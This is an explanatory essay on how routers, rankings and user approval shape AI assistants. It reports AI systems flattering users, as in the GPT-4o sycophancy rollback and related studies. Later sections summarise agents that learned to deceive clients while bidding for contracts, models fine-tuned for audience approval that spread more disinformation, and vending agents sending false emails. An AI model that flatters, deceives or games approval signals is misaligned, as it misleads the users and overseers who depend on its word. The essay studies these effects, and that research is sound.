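The most widely used model router was probably the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The router replaced a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". It sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company continually trained the router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

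These signals can conflict. Someone who switches from the reasoning model to the fast one may have found the slower answers no better, or may just be in a hurry. Correctness is a better measure for a maths problem than for holiday advice, which has no single correct answer.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after the launch users resented losing control and missed older models. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, said it had fixed faults in the routing, and raised usage limits. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which would explain some contradictory answers.

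The router got more people to use reasoning models. Soon after launch, Altman said that their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among ChatGPT Plus subscribers. These figures appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which also summarises WIRED's report on the rollback.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, Go. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select a reasoning model themselves if they wanted one. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI said that free and Go users had indicated in feedback that they preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for free users once the technology had improved.

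Another reason, according to an unnamed source who spoke to WIRED, was that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. WIRED gave no figure for the drop. Cost may also have mattered, since reasoning models are expensive to run and free users don't pay for them. The Decoder points to OpenAI's heavy losses, but OpenAI is not reported to have given cost as the reason.

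All three explanations would lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from the withdrawal which mattered most. OpenAI kept the router for the more expensive plans, which fits the cost explanation, but those subscribers may also have harder questions and more patience. A fall in daily use doesn't establish that the router served people badly, because while some may have given up waiting, others may have got a good answer the first time and had no need to return. OpenAI could tell these cases apart by giving the router to a random half of free users and asking both halves some days later whether their problem had been solved.

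The withdrawal also removed a safeguard, because the router had been sending messages with signs of distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety benchmarks.

### When slow answers save the provider money

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses when a company like OpenAI and its users would want different routes. In the paper's model, users pay a flat subscription, so they lose only time when an answer fails, and they can then try again or give up. Each attempt costs the provider $c$, takes time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$.

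If users keep trying until they succeed, they need $1/p$ attempts on average, so the provider's expected cost is $c/p$ and the user's expected wait is $t/p$. When both models are worth the wait, the provider does best by choosing the model with the lower $c/p$, while users are better off with the lower $t/p$. These can be different models, as in this example.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
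|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | 1 cent | 6 cents |
| Wait per attempt | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Chance of success | 25% | 90% |
| Expected cost until solved | 4 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Expected wait until solved | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |

The provider saves money by using the standard model, even though users would finish sooner with the reasoning model.

Mahmood also found a case in which the provider gains by deliberately slowing its answers. Users give up after one failure if the wait for an attempt exceeds what its chance of success is worth to them. With the standard model, the provider then pays 1 cent for the attempt and has a 75% chance of losing $P$, the expected future revenue it forfeits when a user gives up. If $P$ is 2 cents, the expected cost is 2.5 cents, compared with 4 cents to serve the user until the problem is solved. Slowing answers saves the provider money as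 long as $P$ is below the lower of the two models' $c/p$ (cost per attempt divided by chance of success), which is 4 cents here.

This result doesn't show that any company slows its answers on purpose. The model assumes that users know the routing policy and that each attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, people rarely know the policy, and they can improve their prompts after a failure. When OpenAI withdrew the router, the default became faster for free users, so this isn't an example of slowing. It could be an example of the milder conflict, in which the provider prefers a cheaper model than its users need. But if free users mostly ask easy questions, the fast model may have been better for them too.

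The incentive is different when customers pay per token, as they usually do on OpenRouter. Each retry then brings in more revenue, so a provider has less reason to discourage retries and may profit when a task takes several attempts.

### Letting providers bid

Providers often know more about their models than a router does. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, propose using that knowledge by making providers bid for each request. Each bid states a chance of success and a cost, which together give the score $s = V\hat p - \hat c$. The highest positive score wins, and the provider answers the request. An evaluator then accepts or rejects the answer, and the winner receives

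$$r = V\tilde\mu - H$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $H$ is the runner-up's score, or zero if no other score is positive.

Suppose an accepted answer is worth 100 cents. Provider A expects a 90% chance of acceptance at a cost of 10 cents, so its score is 80. Provider B expects a 70% chance at a cost of 5 cents, so its score is 65. A wins, and it receives 35 cents if the evaluator accepts its answer but owes 65 cents if not. After costs, A expects to earn 15 cents.

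B could win by claiming a 95% chance of acceptance, which would raise its score to 90. It would then receive 100 − 80 = 20 cents if its answer were accepted and owe 80 cents if it were rejected. With a true chance of 70%, it would lose 15 cents on average after costs. Chen and colleagues prove that no provider can expect to gain by misstating its score, as long as rivals' bids don't change its beliefs about how the evaluator will judge its own answer.

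The auction changes the incentive to cut costs. If A could save 5 cents by serving a worse version that the evaluator accepted only 80% of the time, its score would fall from 80 to 75, so the saving wouldn't be worth it. A new provider could also compete without waiting for the router to collect data on it. In simulations and on benchmarks, the auction achieved better combinations of cost and performance than centralised routers. But since winners can owe money, Chen and colleagues suggest that providers keep a reserve to cover losses, which would be harder for small companies.

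Providers in this auction have an incentive to satisfy the evaluator, which may not be the same as serving the user. If the evaluator checks only that a travel assistant found a valid flight within the traveller's budget, a model that stops searching at a €240 seat is as likely to pass as one that finds a €190 seat, and it wins the request because it is cheaper to run.

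## The gap between what users choose and what they value

Replacing an automatic evaluator with users' judgments would help only if users chose what was good for them. Travellers who never hear about the €190 seat can't do that. But even people who have all the facts make choices they regret, such as watching one more episode at one in the morning.

### Two selves, one user

Kleinberg and colleagues, who came up with the potato chip example, built a mathematical model of such choices in which a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user goes through a series of items, which could be posts in a feed or replies from a chatbot. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user carries on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and the researchers treat its preferences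 as the user's real ones.

The model has four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is what each item is worth to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".
- $W$ is what the user's time would have been worth elsewhere, per item.

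On average, the user gets through $1/(1-q)$ items that the reflective self wants, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that it doesn't. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected net value, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose a company tests three changes to its travel assistant. The first adds useful advice on more topics. The second ends every reply with a teaser, such as an offer to reveal a secret beach. The third spreads the original advice over more messages. With $W = 1$, the results might look like this.

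| Version | Replies wanted | Replies not wanted | Value per wanted reply | Total replies | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| More topics | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Teasers | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Same advice, spread out | 9 | 0 | 1.67 | 9 | 6 |

All three changes raise the average session from five replies to nine, but only the first makes the traveller better off. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart.

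The teasers could also mislead the company for a long time. If the company makes them more tempting, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions grow to 14 replies while their value to the traveller falls to 1. Once $p$ passes about 0.91, a visit has negative value and the traveller quits. The company would see steady growth until its customers suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions gives users a net value of exactly zero.

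Engagement is a reasonable guide to what users value when no item strongly tempts them to keep using it and all items are worth about the same. A registry of currency converters probably comes close to meeting these conditions, but a store that also lists AI companions does not.

In the model, return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. Because the reflective self decides whether to open the app, a user who keeps returning must expect the visits to be worth something. If the traveller were offered both the original assistant and the one with teasers, they would open the original. But this assumes the reflective self knows, at least on average, what a visit will be worth, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

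### Answers that flatter

In AI research, "sycophancy" is a model's tendency to agree with people or praise them more than is warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and how it affects people. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to the paper's 2025 preprint.

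In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than people who talked to the other version. They also rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

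Nobody checked whether these people did go back. The experiment also had no neutral version, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval. It compared telling people they were right with telling them they were wrong, and the critical version may have made some people feel guilty about conflicts in which they had behaved well. This is less of a concern in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had blamed in a dispute. The effects on judgment were larger there. In their letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after an approving answer, compared with 75% after a critical one.

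In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking sides. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot's users felt more understood by it than the neutral one's users did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

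Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Many chose it for something it did provide: they tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

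Two other studies from 2026 suggest a limit to how far competition will push chatbots toward flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to flatter, mildly or strongly. In a factual test where a simulated user kept pushing for different answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated neither flattering version above the ordinary model.

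People seem to have disliked an assistant that pushed back, but these ratings don't show that they prefer false answers. The policy questions had no settled answer, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. With roughly 50 people per version in each task, the study could also have missed modest differences.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers the best evidence on the other side. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included choosing investments, solving probability problems and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and others used no chatbot.

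The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. On problems with a right answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it.

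The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it for a later decision, in a test where their answer had real consequences, though this difference was only marginally significant. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

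All four studies are consistent with the idea that approval rises with flattery up to a point, then levels off or falls. People prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticises them, but ordinary models may already flatter them about as much as they like. If so, competition for approval would push a blunt model to flatter more and an extremely flattering one to flatter less. People could still prefer more flattery than is good for them, especially in a quarrel, where the chatbot hears only one side.

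### How user ratings changed GPT-4o

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations researchers had flagged for their potential to disempower the user received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Companies train models on such ratings, so a bias in what people approve of can affect how a model behaves.

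OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this probably happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a request, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

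Adding a signal can change which answer wins, even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if ratings make up 20% of the total, but loses by 7.2 to 6.8 if they make up 40%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. It believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

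OpenAI then used user approval again when deciding whether to launch the update. It gave the new version to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage looked good compared with those for the old one. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. This kind of trial is unlikely to catch a fault in training on user approval, because a model trained to win approval will tend to win it in the trial too.

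OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had led the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

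Users' reactions contributed to both the mistake and the correction. A thumbs-up rates a single pleasant answer, but people who used the model for a weekend could notice that it praised everything. The update is therefore good evidence that quick ratings can hide a fault that becomes obvious with more use, though it does little to show that users want unlimited flattery.

### Companions

Companies that make companion apps sell a relationship with a character that users talk to as a friend or partner. A company could optimise such an app for engagement by training a second model on users' behaviour to predict which replies will keep people talking. The chatbot would write several replies, and the second model would filter out those with low scores. Even if conversations grew longer and users came back more often, the company would not know whether they were better off.

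In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the friendliness of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. The five versions they made ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. The study's 2,028 British participants, all adults, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

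In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment grew over the month. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions, whose users also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet these users did not find the model more helpful, and after four weeks their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who used the relationship-avoiding versions.

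Kirk and colleagues describe this gap as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern, compared with 45% whose liking and wanting both grew. They estimate that one extra person would develop it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, which is a modest effect. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and feeling some sadness at a parting is not a sign of dependence.

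The experiment shows how return visits could make a ranking misleading, but it doesn't settle whether companion apps are bad for their users. The researchers assigned people to a chatbot and told them how often to talk to it. People who seek out a companion may be lonelier than these participants and have more to gain or lose. The conversations may also be worthwhile to someone who values them for their own sake, even without better scores on a health questionnaire.

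Developers may already be moving towards what people find most appealing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was closest to the moderately friendly version, which people liked best and became most attached to. The friendliest version put people off. Selection by user approval would produce this trend, but developers could also have made their models warmer on purpose.

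### The return of GPT-4o

Users' attachment can also keep a model in service. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. Goldman reported that some people had used the models they lost as therapists, friends and romantic partners.

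GPT-4o lasted about six more months in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened. By September 2025, OpenAI could switch emotional or sensitive conversations to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o, so the service users had saved was not quite the one they had known. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Four days later it withdrew the version that let developers use ChatGPT's latest GPT-4o in their own products. Protests continued but did not bring the model back this time.

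Some of the demand clearly reflected practical value. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Others had spent a lot of time learning to get good results from it, or found GPT-5 less creative. For these users, a newer model was not necessarily better, whatever its test scores.

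About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, which can also be a real benefit, since people who feel understood by a chatbot are getting something they value. They also wrote out their reasons, argued with OpenAI in public and, in many cases, kept it up for months, which is more than clicking on an appealing reply. Wu collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026, in which people compared the models' behaviour, questioned whether the replacements were adequate and proposed rules for retiring models. In the two-selves model, much of this looks like the work of the reflective self.

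However, distress at losing something does not show that it was good for you, since people giving up cigarettes feel distress too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest over GPT-4o's removal as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss", and reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Whatever made people attached to GPT-4o also made them campaign for it, and the campaign kept it available for longer. This selection did not require the model to plan anything. OpenAI had partly rolled back the model's flattery in April, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' study became attached to a chatbot that did not measurably improve their wellbeing.

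The posts aren't enough to establish which of these interpretations is right. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and both researchers searched for a hashtag that supporters used, so neither could estimate how many users felt the same way. Lai also argues that removing the choice of model turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, and a person can want that choice without being attached to GPT-4o.

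Both attachment and practical use appeared in 6.3% of posts. GPT-4o was probably valuable to many of the people who fought for it, harmful to some, and both to a few. OpenAI could have learned more by extending access for a random half of the users who asked for it, then comparing how the two halves were doing and which model they preferred six months later.

### Are return visits and payment good evidence?

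An economist might object that users know their own lives better than researchers do. If people keep returning to an assistant and paying for it, it must be worth something to them, an inference economists call revealed preference. Anyone who calls that choice a mistake is putting their own values in place of the users'. The objection has some force against the sycophancy experiments. Cheng and colleagues count a greater willingness to apologise as a good outcome, but someone who has spent years apologising to a difficult relative might disagree.

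Revealed preference works best when users can check a result soon, suffer the consequences if it is bad, and can easily switch to something else. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can run the program to see whether the bug is gone. If the agent keeps failing, the programmer loses working time and tries another agent. Repeat use is then good evidence that the agent fixes bugs, though weaker evidence that its code will be easy to maintain in two years.

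Firms that pay for agents can often check things that individuals can't. Suppose a travel assistant overcharges by €50 a trip. A firm that books 1,000 trips a year loses €50,000, so it's worth paying someone to spend a few days comparing 100 bookings with the fares that were available. A person who takes two trips loses €100 and probably won't ever check. A firm also tends to decide whether to keep an agent at a renewal date, when it has the bills and a competing offer to compare, so it's less likely to choose on impulse.

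This is an argument from incentives, and testing it would require data on which firms renewed and what their agents had achieved. Firms also miss problems. Some providers on OpenRouter were sending customers faulty tool calls before OpenRouter began sorting providers by quality. And the manager who buys an agent may never use it.

An individual's payment is better evidence of value than a long session, because people usually subscribe after some thought. Someone who pays €10 a month presumably expects at least €10 of benefit. But once they have paid, another hour of use costs them nothing, so heavy use doesn't show that the benefit is larger. They may also still be paying because they forgot to cancel.

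The main difficulty with personal advice is that people can't tell what they are missing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they wanted an honest opinion and believed they had received one, they wanted to return because they valued honesty but were mistaken about where to find it. Other people may also be harmed. When a chatbot talks a user out of apologising to a friend, the friend is not a customer and can't rate the chatbot.

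Companion chatbots raise a different problem, because using them can change how much people want them. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, a person may choose differently than they would have before, and it isn't obvious which choice reflects their true preference. Asking people to reflect on their use would help, but it wouldn't fully resolve this, because the person answering has also changed.

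A store that ranks both coding agents and companions by return visits therefore applies one rule to two quite different cases. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between growth and endorsed value could well be positive among the coding agents and negative among the companions, and the average across the whole store would hide that difference.

Delayed harm is the hardest kind to detect from usage data. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot made people feel better after each conversation, but over three weeks it harmed how they felt about their friends and families. A store that updated its charts weekly would have recorded satisfied customers throughout. Updating less often would not have revealed the harm, because usage data doesn't show how customers' friendships are going.

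## How developers and agents adapt to the ranking

A developer whose travel assistant is slipping down a weekly chart could build a better fare search, which would help travellers, but a catchier description or a teaser at the end of each reply might do more for the assistant's rank. Developers already work on appeal by rewriting tool descriptions to suit the AI models that read them, and Meta tried 27 private variants on Arena. In the Price equation, these changes belong to transmission because the agents themselves change. Pilgrim and colleagues' market for arithmetic showed that selection can ruin a trait even when no agent learns. The trait can deteriorate faster when developers and agents do learn.

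### Dividing effort between quality and appeal

Let $q$ be the effort a developer puts into quality, which raises endorsed value, and $a$ the effort put into appeal, which only improves the ranking signal. Suppose this effort costs $(q^2+a^2)/2$, so each improvement costs more than the last, and the ranking pays $(1-k)q + ka$, where $k$ is the weight it puts on appeal. The developer's profit is

$$(1-k)q + ka - \frac{q^2+a^2}{2}.$$

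An extra unit of quality brings in $1-k$ and costs $q$, so the developer does best by choosing $q = 1-k$. By the same reasoning, the best level of appeal is $a = k$. A ranking that rewards only quality leads to a quality of 1, while one that puts 70% of its weight on appeal leads to 0.3. A developer who keeps whichever changes improve the rank will reach the same levels without intending to.

Larger rewards increase the benefit users get from a good ranking, but they can also increase the harm from a bad one. If the reward for ranking well is four times as large, the developer puts four times as much effort into both quality and appeal, so with $k = 0.7$ quality rises to 1.2 and appeal to 2.8. Users gain if appeal is harmless. But if each unit of appeal harms them as much as a unit of quality helps them, their net value falls from −0.4 to −1.6.

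Quality and appeal can also support each other. A clear explanation of luggage fees informs travellers and pleases them. To represent this, subtract $sqa$ from the cost, where $s$ measures how much work on one makes the other cheaper. The best quality is then

$$q = \frac{1-k+sk}{1-s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, moving 70% of the weight to appeal lowers quality from 1.33 to 0.87, a fall of 35% instead of 70%. Speed and thoroughness are more likely to conflict, and with $s = -0.5$, the same ranking leads the developer to put no effort into quality. A flawed ranking therefore does the most damage to qualities that make a product less appealing.

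### Creators who compete for recommendations

The user in this model never leaves, but Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, studied a model in which users can. Several creators compete on a platform that recommends whatever gets the most engagement. Quality and "gaming tricks" such as clickbait both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users don't consume content if they would lose more from its tricks than they would gain from its quality.

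A creator who adds tricks must also add enough quality to keep the user, so the two rise together. Suppose each unit of tricks cancels the benefit of one unit of quality, a unit of quality costs 1, and a creator is willing to spend 1 in total. If tricks are free, the creator can add one unit of each. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the creator can add only 0.67 units of each, so making tricks more expensive lowers quality. Users gain nothing in either case, because the tricks cancel the benefit of the quality.

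Immorlica and colleagues proved the result about costs for users who all have the same tolerance for tricks. They also proved that these users would do better with random recommendations than with engagement ranking, provided that they get some value from content made without effort. Random recommendations give creators no reason to use tricks. When users differ in their tolerance, either method can be better for them.

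To see whether tricks and quality rise together, the researchers used a survey in which 1,730 people had rated tweets. Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, though the correlation was weak (0.13 in personalised feeds). The researchers used favourites to measure quality, which is doubtful because anger may itself attract favourites.

In this theory, users know what content is worth to them when they decide whether to consume it, which limits how much clickbait creators can use. An assistant that misses cheaper seats faces no similar limit.

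A ranking can also influence which users developers build for. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, analysed rankings that score the match $m_i$ between each item and a user, then show item $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{m_j/\tau}}.$$

When $\tau$ is small, the best match nearly always wins. A larger $\tau$ spreads exposure more evenly, as platforms do when they explore by showing items they know little about.

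Suppose a store has 20 travel assistants, and 10% of its users need step-free hotels. An assistant scores 1 with the users it is built for and 0.5 with everyone else. If 19 developers serve the majority, the twentieth would get 5% of all exposure by doing the same. Specialising in step-free travel would get that developer 8.9% with $\tau = 0.1$, but only 3.6% with $\tau = 1$. At the higher value, users who need step-free hotels see the specialist only slightly more often than each of the other assistants, so the developer would get more exposure by serving the majority.

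Hron and colleagues proved that with enough exploration, no creator can gain much by departing from the broadly appealing content that everyone else makes. Creators converged this way in simulations based on film and music ratings. With little exploration they moved into niches, and in some versions of the game-theoretic model no stable arrangement exists. This complicates the case for exploration, which routers and stores need to discover good newcomers. Giving each newcomer a small trial share need not cause this convergence, as long as the ranking still strongly favors good matches.

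A store could easily miss this effect in testing. It can compare two rankings within a week by showing them to different users, but developers take longer to adapt and are hard to split into separate groups. The theory is also limited because it leaves out differences in quality and assumes that creators know how the ranking will score anything they make.

### Training a model to win over an audience

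Developers can also train a model directly on what an audience prefers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with two versions of each. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and picked one.

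The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to write more like the message most of the audience chose. The second, which El and Zou called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and events for harmful content. These results are for text feedback.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Harm measured | Before | After |
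|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models, so harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

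El and Zou summarised their results, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, in percentages that sound more dramatic than the table. Their largest figure, 188.6% more disinformation for a 7.5% gain in engagement, is for Qwen's posts. About three more posts in every hundred were false, and Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests instead of 50%. Llama's posts also won more often, but they became more accurate.

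The other headline pairs combine results from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing both came from Llama, but the first was under rejection fine-tuning and the second under text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen.

It is also unclear how much the false claims helped. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model won only 50.1% of contests. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of fine-tuning. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages could test this.

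The simulated audience couldn't penalise false claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer could have checked the material when the case arrived. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could also draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. They got similar results with an audience defined by age, education and income, so the effect doesn't depend on the original 20 personalities.

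### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt by revising its own prompt, without training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who knew the truth. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions once.

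The six models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When they hadn't been told whether they were allowed to deceive, they won 2% to 10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20% to 48% after it. Their abilities hadn't changed, so they had become better at persuading the client. The share of their turns that contained deception also rose, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

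Deception can't explain all of this improvement, because from the start the models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Explicit permission made them deceive more, but without a rewrite they still won at most 12% of contracts.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents, labelled "honesty-guided", to look for honest strategies when they rewrote their instructions. With this instruction, Gemini won every contract. The auditor found deception in about 40% of its turns, a smaller share than in the ordinary condition, but counted more false claims per session (more than five, compared with fewer than four).

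In nine new scenarios, Qwen won every contract when it used instructions it had written to deceive, and 67% when it used those it had written under guidance to be honest. Ying and colleagues concluded that deception transfers better than honesty, and called deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace. A single rewrite isn't enough to establish that, and the "honest" agents were a poor test of honesty. The client also never found out whether the winner could do the work.

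Agents that compete without special training also mislead each other, but the most capable ones don't seem to do it more. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on 13 leading models as they ran rival vending businesses for a simulated year. The researchers classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the agents as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. The odds that an agent would send such an email were 1.65 times as high when it was replying to one, and 1.58 times as high when its stock was low.

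Models that earned more when running a business alone were no more likely to send misaligned emails. This is evidence against the idea that better models succeed by lying, though it doesn't show whether a given lie was profitable.

### When users copy each other

Users adapt too, by copying people whose assistants do well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, selfish or collective. The models had already written strategies for each attitude, and software played these strategies against one another in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's choices if the peer had earned more.

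In one game, each assistant could keep one unit or put it in a pot, which was doubled and split equally among the group. In a group of four, contributors got back half of their own unit. In a group of 64, they got back about 3% of it. The table shows the average total payoff after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff |
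|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a pot | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a limited resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

When groups were small, a few with mostly collective assistants did well enough for others to copy them. In large groups, selfish assistants took over in all three games and nearly everyone ended up worse off.

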